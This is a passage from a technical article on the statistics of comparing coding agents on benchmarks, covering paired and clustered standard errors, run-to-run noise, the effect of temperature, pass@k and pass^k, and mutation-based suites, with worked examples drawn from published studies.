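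For closely related systems, the rule instead overestimates the noise. The two SWE-Fixer entries mentioned earlier had far less noise between them than it predicts. The overestimate is smaller for leading entries on SWE-bench Verified. At a pass rate of 75%, the rule implies about 94 disagreements in 500 tasks, but Liu and colleagues found a median of 61 between adjacent entries in the top thirty. That makes the paired error about 1.6 percentage points rather than 1.9. For the tied top two, with 36 disagreements, it is 1.2 rather than 1.8. A reader who applies the rule to current leaders will therefore be somewhat too cautious. The rule also fails when an evaluator averages several runs, because averaging reduces the paired error much more than the error of one model's score.

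### Near the ceiling

High scores leave few tasks on which two models can differ. Suppose, in another invented case, that A solves 485 of 500 tasks (97%) and B solves 480 (96%). The evidence for A is strongest if it solves everything B solves and five tasks more. Five fair coins all land the same way with probability 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625, so even this result is not significant at the 5% level. The evidence is weaker if B also solves some tasks that A fails. If A alone solves 7 tasks and B alone solves 2, the p-value is 0.18. At 20 and 15, the most they could disagree, it is 0.50.

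The paired standard error is misleading here. When all five disagreements favor one model, it is 0.44 points, so the one-point lead is more than two standard errors from zero and would look significant. A normal distribution is a poor approximation with only five disagreements, and the exact test avoids this problem. For this reason, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact test below 25 disagreements and an approximation above that.

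The best agents on SWE-Bench Pro V2 fail about four of its 642 tasks. A new agent that solved every task would outperform one of them on at most those four, for a p-value of 0.125, so a single run per task can't establish that any new agent is better than they are.

Repeating the runs helps show whether model A is better than model B on this suite. If A passes its five extra tasks in all ten runs and B never does, A is almost certainly better. But the evidence that A is better at tasks of this kind still comes from only five tasks, and an evaluator would need harder tasks to test the general claim.

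### When the pairs do not match

A paired difference measures the models only if both attempted the same task under the same conditions. If A had two hours per task and B had thirty minutes, part of the difference comes from the time limits, even if its standard error is small. Such a precise estimate of the wrong quantity may even do more harm than a vague one. Chandrahas notes that *evalci* cannot correct for inconsistent evaluation procedures.

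For coding agents, the largest such difference is often the scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools and controls how it works through a task. Liu and colleagues found entries on SWE-bench Verified that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine different scaffolds. These entries solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, while the scores of the top thirty entries differ by at most 44 tasks. Some of the range across scaffolds reflects how much effort each team put in, so it doesn't measure the effect of the scaffolds alone.

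A leaderboard entry describes a model and scaffold together, so a paired test between two entries compares those combinations. A fixed correction can't remove the scaffold's effect, because the better of two scaffolds for one model was sometimes the worse for another. Evaluators who want to compare models should run both in the same scaffold, and buyers should test each model in the setup they plan to use.

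If a maintainer repairs a test or rewords a request between the two evaluations, A and B have attempted different tasks under the same name. The evaluator can pair the results on the unchanged tasks and leave out the rest, or run both models again on the new version.

Timeouts and crashes break pairs less visibly, by leaving a task without a valid result from one of the models. The vulnerability study counts a missing run as a miss. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which tests whether one model's review improves another's code, keeps only the 116 tasks on which all six of its conditions gave a valid result.

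Whether the evaluator counts timeouts as failures or drops those tasks can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in the invented example, B ran out of time on 6 of the 15 tasks that only A solved. A leads by 15 to 10 if timeouts count as failures, but B leads by 10 to 9 if the evaluator drops those 6 tasks.

Dropping tasks is reasonable when the evaluator's servers failed. But when a model times out because it is slow, dropping those tasks inflates its score by removing the ones it found hardest. Liu and colleagues recommend setting the rule for dropping tasks before the runs start, publishing the number of missing results, and reporting the score with and without the dropped tasks.

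### Why leaderboards leave out the paired error

A paired error applies to two models, so a leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show the paired error for every comparison. Thirty models make 435 pairs. Wang gives the example of two very similar models and a third unlike either. The paired error is small between the similar two and large between either of them and the third, so an error bar that is right for one comparison is wrong for the other.

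Some leaderboards avoid this problem by comparing every model with one fixed reference model, or by combining all the head-to-head results into one rating, as Chatbot Arena does. Both methods leave out information specific to the pair of models a reader wants to compare.

This is a good reason not to print a paired error beside each score, but readers can still compute one if the leaderboard publishes every model's result on every task. They can use those results to build the two-by-two table for any pair of models. SWE-bench's maintainers publish these results, and Liu and colleagues used them to audit 254 submissions without running a model. For a report that covers only a few models, Miller suggests a small extra table with the difference, its standard error, its interval and the correlation for each pair.

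Chandrahas's own case study had no such file. It compares nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, for which only the overall scores were public, so the comparison had to be unpaired. After correcting for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. One was the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Before the correction, that gap is about 2.2 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. If the correlation between the two models' scores on each question were 0.5, it would be about 3.1 standard errors in a paired comparison, which would probably have been significant even after the correction.

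Wang asks leaderboards to publish several runs per task. One run per task is enough for McNemar's test, but you can't tell from it how much of the disagreement between two models would disappear if both were run again.

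## Repeated runs of the same task

Running a model again on the same tasks shows how much its score varies by chance. In the invented 500-task example, where each model passes about 60% of its attempts, a model's total typically differs from its own average by about seven tasks, or 1.4 percentage points. Real coding agents' scores vary by about as much, even at settings that should make every run identical.

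### Why runs differ

Repeated runs can give different results partly because the software normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities that the model computes. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same request always produces the same text.

In practice it doesn't, partly because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A server may change the order of its sums depending on its hardware, how it splits the work, and how many users' requests it processes in one batch. The resulting differences in probability are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Bjarnason,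 Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, list these causes from earlier work but do not measure them separately.

A coding agent also runs commands and reads their output, which can vary too. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) tested agents at temperature 0 on Web-Bench, a suite of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each, and searched the logs for reasons the results changed. Sometimes an agent contacted a web server before it had finished starting, got an error and began trying to fix it. Some commands finished within the 60-second limit on one run and exceeded it on another. Directory listings came back in a different order, so the agent edited a different file first. The logs can't rule out rounding as another cause, because the models ran on outside services.

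Small differences grow because each new token depends on everything before it, including the output of earlier commands. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token. In one pair, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. Both runs were at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file and later inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

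Runs of the same task usually diverge early. For DeepSWE-Preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, the median first difference was at token 5 with temperature 1.0 and token 56 with temperature 0, both within roughly the first 1% of a run. Nearly all pairs of runs diverge, but on most tasks they still end with the same result.

### Sixty thousand attempts on one suite

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs by making 60,000 attempts at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used three models, the third being Devstral 2, a large coding model from the French company Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They tested each combination at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0, and ran each of the twelve resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks.

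| Pass rate in %, mean ± standard deviation over ten runs of the suite | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral 2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
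| Devstral 2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Each configuration's best and worst scores over ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. That range would widen with more runs, since ten draws from a bell curve span about three standard deviations on average and a hundred draws span about five. The standard deviation does not grow in this way, so it is better for planning. Its median over the twelve configurations is about 1.5 points.

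With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 points or more about one time in six. Papers often report improvements of this size after running each system once. Measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues support their warning that such an improvement may be noise.

### What a lower temperature does

Temperature 0 did not reduce the run noise of any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, which shows that it does not make an agent repeatable. In four of them the standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature, but ten runs are too few to show that the increase is real, because a standard deviation estimated from ten scores is typically off by about a quarter.

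Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the ability being tested. DeepSWE-Preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other when its temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to get repeatable results would have measured a much weaker system than the one people use. Devstral 2, whose recommended temperature is only 0.2, scored about the same at both settings.

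Even where temperature 0 makes a model repeatable, Miller's objection that it turns run noise into task noise still applies. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being correct varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The task variance, which is the variance of these chances, is 1/12. The average run variance is 1/6, so the total is 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. This reduces the run variance to zero but raises the task variance to 1/4.

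In Miller's first example, setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reduce the variance with one run per question. With many runs it makes the variance worse, because averaging could have brought it down to 1/12 but now can't reduce it at all. In the second example, the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions. Temperature 0 then raises the task variance about fivefold and moves the average score from 67% to 75%. Miller advises leaving the temperature alone unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature.

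Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, leaves the average score unchanged. But Wang calls this method brittle because it only works on exactly the same model. Averaging over several runs doesn't change the average score either, and it also works when the models differ.

### From a standard deviation to a number of runs

Suppose two agents each attempt the whole suite *n* times, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of *σ* from one run of the suite to the next. Each average then has a standard error of *σ*/√*n*, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). The detectable difference is 2.8 times that. Setting it equal to the gain of interest, *Δ*, and solving for *n* gives

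*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *σ* / *Δ*)² ≈ 15.7 × (*σ* / *Δ*)².

With *σ* = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain requires 15.7 × 0.5625 = 8.8, or 9 runs of the suite by each agent. Detecting a 1-point gain requires 15.7 × 2.25 = 35.3, or 36 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give these planning figures. On 500 tasks, 36 runs by each of two agents come to 36,000 attempts. Detecting a 1-point gain would take 8 runs for their least variable configuration (*σ* = 0.7 points) and 51 for their most variable (1.8 points).

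All of these figures apply only to the fixed 500 tasks, because the spread of repeated scores doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks. Nine runs are usually enough to detect a true 2-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, but a lead on similar tasks in general is harder to establish.

In the running example, task noise alone gives A's lead over B a standard error of 0.9 points, so the detectable difference is at least 2.5 points however many runs the evaluator makes. If A's true lead on tasks of this kind is 2 points, the evaluator will find a significant lead on such tasks only about 43% of the time with nine runs of each model, and about 61% of the time with unlimited runs.

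This floor depends on how similar the two systems are. It would be only 0.6 points using Wang's typical task part for a pair of models on SWE-bench Verified, which is 0.22 points. That is probably too low for rival products, but it may be about right for a developer testing whether a change to one component of an agent helped, and the planning figures should be close for that purpose. A buyer comparing products from two companies needs more tasks as well as more runs.

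### One, three, five and ten runs

The first few repeats reduce the error far more than later ones do. In this table, the two invented models attempt the same 500 tasks, and the analysis is paired.

| Invented example: runs per task by each model | Attempts in all | Detectable difference, "on this suite" | Detectable difference, "on tasks of this kind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.6 points | 6.1 points |
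| 3 | 3,000 | 3.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Unlimited | – | 0 | 2.5 points |

For the claim about tasks of this kind, going from one run to three lowers the detectable difference by 2 points. Going from five to ten requires more than twice as many extra attempts but lowers it by less than half a point. According to Miller, more runs have little effect once the run variance divided by the number of runs is much smaller than the task variance. In this example, the two are equal at five runs.

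Repeated runs help less when the aim is to measure one model. Five runs per task lower the standard error of model A's score from 2.2 points to 1.8, and more runs cannot bring it below 1.7. The section on planning covers how to divide a fixed budget between tasks and runs.

### Estimating run noise from a few runs

Evaluators who do repeat a suite often run it three times and report the standard deviation of the three scores. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for eight combinations of agent, model and suite in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.0%, 75.5% and 75.5% on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which gives a standard deviation of 0.87 points.

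A standard deviation measured from three scores can be far from the true one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured value (using a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom). For Claude Code, that is 0.45 to 5.5 points. The interval narrows to 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value with five scores, and to 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten.

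The uncertainty is greater when planning how many runs to do, because that number depends on the square of the standard deviation. An evaluator who estimated a standard deviation of 1.5 points from three scores and wanted to detect a 2-point gain might need anywhere from 3 to 350 runs.

Another of the eight results shows how far off such an estimate can be. MiniMax-M3, in a simple scaffold called Mini-SWE-Agent, scored 78.0%, 71.5% and 76.0% on the same 200 tasks, which gives an estimated standard deviation of 3.3 points. If luck on one task is independent of luck on another, the true standard deviation can't exceed √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), where *p* is the pass rate and *N* the number of tasks. It reaches that limit, 3.1 points here, only if every task has the same chance *p* of success. The estimate is above the limit, so either the three scores happened to fall unusually far apart, or something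 affected many tasks in the same run.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are rough, with a typical error of 52%. They still use them to judge single runs, and count a change in Claude Code's pass rate as robust if it is at least 1.65 points, or about three tasks in 200. They set that threshold as if the standard deviation were known, but it is estimated from three scores. Allowing for that would raise the threshold to about 2.9 points. Their main findings are about cost and still hold when they assume the noise is 1.5 times as large.

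The remedy is to use the results on individual tasks, which the evaluator already has. Wang recommends this too. If a model passes *c* of *m* runs at a task, the estimated run variance for that task is

*m*/(*m* − 1) × (*c*/*m*) × (1 − *c*/*m*).

The first factor corrects for measuring the spread around the observed pass rate instead of the true one. With three runs, the estimate for a task is 0 if all three agree and 1/3 if they don't. A single task's estimate is very crude, but averaging the estimates over the suite gives a good estimate of the run variance. Dividing that average by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the run-to-run standard deviation of the score.

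In the invented example, about 150 of the 500 tasks would have mixed results over three runs. The average variance per task is 150 × 1/3 ÷ 500 = 0.10, so the standard deviation of a run's score is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. This estimate is typically off by 3 or 4%, instead of 52%, using the same attempts. With only two runs per task, the error would be about 5%.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to do this with real results. GLM-5.1 was run five times on each of 32 test cases based on everyday programming work. It passed every time on 15 cases and failed every time on one. On seven cases, one run differed from the other four, which gives an estimated variance of 0.20 for each case. On the other nine, the runs split three to two, which gives 0.30. The average over all 32 cases is 0.13, so the standard deviation of the overall pass rate between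 runs is about 6 percentage points.

The leaderboard in *AgentLens* looks steadier than that because its main score averages the pass rate with five ratings from a model acting as judge. That score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100 over the five runs. On pass rate alone, Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 81.2% to 75.0% after one run each, a gap of two cases that variation between runs could easily produce.

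Pooling over tasks assumes that luck on different tasks is independent, so it leaves out anything that helps or harms a whole run, such as an overloaded server. If the overall scores from ten or so runs vary much more than the pooled estimate predicts, the evaluator should look for a shared cause.

### Other agents and suites

The run variance per task doesn't depend on the size of the suite, so it also lets us compare studies. Most of the figures in this table are back-calculated from published scores or counts.

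| Study | Tasks | Models | Runs per task | Run variance per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-Preview, Devstral 2 | 10 | 0.02 to 0.16, average 0.09 |
| Hu and colleagues | 200, SWE-bench Verified; 100, SWE-bench Pro | Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 3 | average 0.11 |
| Podivilov and colleagues | 32, everyday Java work | GLM-5.1 | 5 | 0.13 |
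| Yang and colleagues | up to 980, Web-Bench | MiniMax M2.7, GLM-5 | 2 | about 0.06 |
| Invented example | 500 | A and B | any | 0.10 |

The invented value is close to the value for most of these agents. The share of tasks on which two runs disagree is twice the run variance, so at a variance of 0.10, a repeat changes the result on about one task in five.

The Web-Bench figure is the least reliable. Yang and colleagues compared two evaluations of the same model that differed only in the help it got after failing a first attempt. The result of the first attempt differed between the two on 11.5% of tasks for MiniMax M2.7 and 12.7% for GLM-5. Some of these differences may be effects of the help, though Yang and colleagues treat them all as noise. An agent that fails a task twice skips the rest of the project, so help on one task can determine whether the agent reaches the next.

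Under the same rule, one early failure can make a model fail a whole project. On a project built with the Next.js framework, MiniMax M2.7 solved half the tasks within two attempts in one evaluation and none in the other, with no help in either.

Results on short programming exercises vary less between runs. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same set-up as the LeetCode study described earlier, with 100 problems, five runs of each and a low temperature for most models. The run variance ranged from about 0.01 for Qwen-Turbo to 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (These values include the correction factor *m*/(*m* − 1), which the published column seems to omit.) The models answered in a single step without tools, which gives runs fewer chances to diverge, but the low temperature may also have reduced the variance.

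None of these studies includes repeated runs of the models that lead coding benchmarks in autumn 2026. The closest evidence is GPT 5.4's result on SWE Atlas. Its average pass rate and the much lower share of tasks it passed in all three runs imply a run variance between 0.07 and 0.14, similar to that of the weaker models in the table. A newer model's noise depends heavily on how hard the suite is for it. The run variance can't exceed *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average pass rate, so an agent that solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 has a run-to-run standard deviation of at most 0.3 points. On a suite where the same agent solves half the tasks, this limit is much looser, and there is no reason to assume its results would be steadier than those of older models.

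A suite score averages out luck over hundreds of tasks, but someone using an agent on one job gets no such averaging. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by how often it ranked a late flight above a punctual one, on a million flights the agents never saw. They tested three agents with two models each and ran each pairing 52 times.

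The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the averages of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095. With three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, by the same formula as before. A larger model from the same family improved the average score by 0.0091. This difference was clearly significant over about 150 runs per model, but the smaller model still won 28% of single-run comparisons. These results come from one machine-learning task, so they show how unreliable a single trial can be but not which agent is better in general.

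### pass@k and pass^k

An average pass rate treats a model that solves 60% of tasks every time the same as one that solves every task 60% of the time. Two other measures separate them. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a model passes *c* of *m* runs at a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

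pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The suite's score is the average over tasks. With *k* = 1 both formulas give *c*/*m*, the ordinary pass rate.

Suppose a model passes three of five runs at a task, and *k* is 2. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three have two passes, six have one pass and one failure, and one has two failures. So pass@2 is 9/10 and pass^2 is 3/10. Squaring the observed pass rate of 60% would give 0.36 instead. Squaring overestimates pass^2 on average, because an observed rate above the true chance raises the square by more than a rate equally far below lowers it.

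| Share of tasks, in % | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, either model | 60 | 79 | 41 |
| Devstral 2 in nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 |
| DeepSWE-Preview in R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5.1, 32 *AgentLens* cases | 72.5 | 96.9 | 46.9 |

The average pass rate alone doesn't determine either measure. If Devstral 2 had the same 63.5% chance of solving each task, it would pass all five attempts on about 10% of them. It passes all five on 49.1% because it solves many tasks nearly every time.

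Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k a pessimistic one. Devstral 2's two figures are 27 points apart, but its ten actual scores all fell between 61.8% and 65.0%, because good luck on some tasks offsets bad luck on others. The gap between the two figures is therefore not an error bar around the model's score.

pass@k is the relevant measure for someone who can afford *k* attempts and has a reliable way to recognize a good one, such as a thorough set of tests. Without such a check, they would have several patches and no way to choose between them. pass^k is more relevant when a job has to work every time with nobody checking, as in an automated nightly update.

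The better model can depend on which of the two purposes you have. In the LeetCode results from Zhou, Choi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53.8% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 52.8%, but Claude passed all five attempts on 43% of the problems and Gemini on 36%. With 100 problems, that seven-problem gap may be due to chance, so it needs the same paired test as any other lead.

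Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how much extra attempts improve results on the flight-delay task. They discarded runs that had broken the task's rules, then kept the best of three attempts based on data the agents were allowed to use. On the unseen flights, this improved the typical result by 0.0081 over a single attempt, almost as much as the average gain from switching to the larger model.

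## Mutants and other related items

Ten mutants of one program give less information than ten unrelated tasks. Ten tasks from one software project also give less, but the difference is smaller. For mutants, the difference depends on how the evaluator uses them and on whether several of them share a run.

### Three uses of mutants

In the first kind of suite, the model writes tests and the grader counts how many planted faults they catch. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built one from the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 planted faults in the files that the real fix had changed. It might, for example, change "at least 50 items" to "more than 50 items", which goes wrong only when there are exactly 50. Each mutant had to fail at least one of the tests that the real fix had made pass. A model then wrote ten sets of tests for each task, and the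 researchers kept only mutants that had escaped more than three of the ten sets. This left 1,664 mutants, about three per task.

The evaluated model writes one set of tests per task, and the grader runs those tests on all of that task's mutants. In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests caught 71.7% of the mutants and DeepSeek-V3.1's caught 39.1%. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores tests in a similar way on 3,909 Python functions. The tests from its 12 models caught 40.2% of the mutants on average.

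How far one model leads another depends heavily on how the faults were made. Sun and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in Mini-SWE-Agent. Claude led by 75.4% to 72.9% on mutants made by fixed rules, such as swapping one operator for another, and by 63.7% to 36.2% on mutants made by an agent. Which model planted the faults mattered much less. In a related task, using DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen3-Coder instead of Claude to plant them changed every score by less than 1.5 points.

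In the second kind of suite, the model receives a faulty program and has to repair it. For HumanEvalFix, part of *OctoPack* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues planted a fault by hand in the solution to each of HumanEval's 164 problems, in each of six programming languages. The resulting 984 faulty programs come from only 164 different problems.

The third kind changes the task itself, to check whether a model that solves one version also solves the others. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson wrote 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or strings. One asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two positions. Their suite, Turbulence, fills in each template in 100 ways, which gives 6,000 questions. Each of 22 models answered every question five times at each of two temperatures.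 Many models solved some versions of a template and failed others that differed only in the numbers.

The versions in Turbulence have different correct answers. *MuCoCo* (Chua, Lwin and Soremekun, 2026) instead makes changes that should not affect what a program does, such as renaming its variables or turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. It compares each model's result on the original with its result on the mutant. The two were inconsistent in 14.8% of 147,935 pairs, ranging from 2.9% for GPT-5 to 21.2% for Llama 3.1. Part of this is probably run noise, so an evaluator has to subtract the disagreement between two runs of the original to isolate the effect of the changes.

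### The mutation score

A set of tests kills a mutant if it passes on the correct program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compute it as

mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants that compile − duplicates).

A duplicate has the same text as the original program or another mutant. An equivalent mutant has different text but behaves exactly like the original. For instance, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one runs the same way whether its condition is "*i* is less than 10" or "*i* is not 10". No test can kill an equivalent mutant, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so they usually stay in the denominator.

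Equivalent mutants lower every score because no test can kill them. Suppose 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent. Perfect tests would score 90%. If model A's tests kill 70% of the other 90 mutants and model B's kill 60%, their scores are 63% and 54%, and A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 9. The ranking stays the same because both scores fall by the same proportion.

Duplicate mutants can make one model look better than another when both catch the same number of distinct faults. Suppose ten mutants consist of eight different faults and two extra copies of one of them. Models A and B each catch four of the eight faults, but only A catches the copied one. A then scores 6 out of 10 and B scores 4.

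Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often both problems occur in Java programs. Two established rule-based tools, PIT and Major, produced no duplicates. Duplicates made up 4.5% to 37.1% of the mutants generated by language models, and around 7% for most models. Comparing the mutants' text removes these duplicates but misses mutants that are written differently and behave the same.

The figures for equivalent mutants are less certain because people had to judge the mutants by hand. The study reports 2.0% for Major and 3.1% for GPT-4o. Its samples were sized for a margin of error of 10 points, which takes about 96 mutants per generator, so the two figures correspond to roughly two and three mutants.

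The mutation score also depends on which generator made the mutants. In this study, the projects' own tests scored from 51% to 79% across generators. Two models' mutation scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed on the same mutants.

A third distortion comes from tests that fail on the correct program, since they may also fail on every mutant. In Mini-SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote tests that failed on the original bug and passed on the real fix for only 10.2% of the *SWE-Mutation* tasks, yet its tests detected 36.2% of the mutants. No task has more than five mutants, so over half of those detections must have come from tests that failed this check. Some of these tests may have failed it only because they missed the original bug, which does not distort the mutant results. But if a test fails on the fixed program, its failure on a mutant is no evidence that it found the fault.

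### Why ten mutants are not ten tasks

Mutants of one program share most of their code and their purpose. If a model is wrong about what a function should return for an empty list, its tests will probably miss every fault affecting empty lists. After the first of these mutants, testing the model on a second adds less information than testing it on a mutant of a different program.

Suppose that a task has *M* mutants, that each result has variance *V*, and that any two results from the same task have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their sum contains *M* variances and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances of *ρV* each. Dividing by *M*² gives the variance of their average:

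(*V* / *M*) × [1 + (*M* − 1) × *ρ*].

The first factor is what *M* independent results would give. The second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*M* − 1) × correlation.

With 100 tasks, 10 mutants of each and a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same task, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 results are equivalent to 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182, independent results. They would be equivalent to 1,000 if the correlation were 0, and to 100 if it were 1. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more mutants per task cannot raise the equivalent number above 100 / 0.5 = 200.

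Ignoring the correlation produces many false positives. In this example, the true standard error is √5.5 (about 2.3) times the one calculated by treating the 1,000 results as independent. Two equally good models would show a "significant" difference about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

Turbulence has even larger clusters. If the correlation between versions of a template were also 0.5, its 6,000 questions would be equivalent to about 119 independent ones. The scores of single models appear to be strongly clustered, since the best models solved nearly all versions of most templates but did much worse on 9 to 14 of the 60.

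In a comparison of two models, the relevant correlation is between paired differences. Shared difficulty makes each model's scores cluster but cancels in the paired differences, as it does with ordinary tasks. The differences can still cluster when a program suits one model better than the other, or when one lucky or unlucky run affects several mutants at once.

### One run for all mutants, or one for each

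In a repair suite or in Turbulence, the model makes a fresh attempt at every mutant, so chance success or failure on one does not affect the next. In *SWE-Mutation*, the model writes one set of tests for each task, and those tests are run against all of the task's mutants. If the model leaves out an important check on that run, several mutants may go undetected for the same reason.

To separate the sources of noise, let *N* be the number of tasks, *M* the number of mutants per task and *K* the number of runs by each model. The variance of the paired difference has three parts:

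- *V*(task) is the variance of A's true lead from one task to another, after averaging over each task's mutants.
- *V*(mutant) is the variance of A's true lead from one mutant to another within a task.
- *V*(run) is A's run variance plus B's.

With a fresh run for every mutant, the variance of the mean difference is

[*V*(task) + *V*(mutant) / *M* + *V*(run) / (*M* × *K*)] / *N*.

When one set of tests faces all the mutants, the run part has to be split. *V*(shared) comes from luck that helps or harms the tests on all mutants of the task, and *V*(separate) from luck that affects one mutant only. The variance becomes

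[*V*(task) + *V*(mutant) / *M* + *V*(shared) / *K* + *V*(separate) / (*M* × *K*)] / *N*.

More mutants do not reduce *V*(shared). The model has to write a new set of tests, or the evaluator has to add tasks.

In the running example, the paired difference has a variance of 0.24, with 0.20 from runs and 0.04 from lasting differences between the models. Suppose that the 0.04 splits evenly between tasks and mutants, and that mutants of the same task share half of the run variance. If the same set of tests is run on all mutants, the correlation between two mutants of one task is (0.02 + 0.10) / 0.24 = 0.5, as above. With a fresh run for each mutant, the correlation is 0.02 / 0.24, or about 0.08.

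| Invented example: 100 tasks, one run | Worth in independent results | Standard error of A's lead | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mutant per task | 100 | 4.9 points | 13.7 points |
| Ten mutants, all facing one set of tests | 182 | 3.6 points | 10.2 points |
| Ten mutants, a fresh run for each | 571 | 2.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Ten mutants, wrongly counted as independent | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |

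Fresh runs make the mutants about three times as useful, but they require 1,000 attempts per model rather than 100. If each model instead wrote five sets of tests per task, and each set was run on all ten mutants, the standard error would be 2.1 points with 500 attempts per model.

Limiting the claim to this suite removes the task and mutant parts of the error but leaves the shared run noise. With one set of tests per task, the standard error falls only from 3.6 points to 3.3. With fresh runs, it falls to 1.4.

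Comparisons in a consistency suite can also share a run, though this is harder to notice. Chua and colleagues compare a model's stored result on the original task with its result on each of that task's mutants. If the model solved the original by luck, it may look inconsistent on several mutants at once. The evaluator should treat all pairs that share an original result as one cluster.

### The clustered standard error

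An evaluator can calculate the standard error of a lead without knowing any of these variances. If every task has the same number of mutants, the evaluator can average the paired differences within each task and apply the ordinary paired formula to the task averages. Those averages already include the noise from mutants and runs, whether shared or not.

Miller gives a formula that also works for clusters of different sizes. Let *d* be the paired difference on one item, *d̄* the average over all *n* items, and *S* the sum of (*d* − *d̄*) over the items in one cluster. Then

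clustered paired standard error = √(sum of *S*² over all clusters) / *n*.

Squaring each cluster's sum adds the products of different items in that cluster. When the items' results are positively correlated, these products are mostly positive and raise the standard error.

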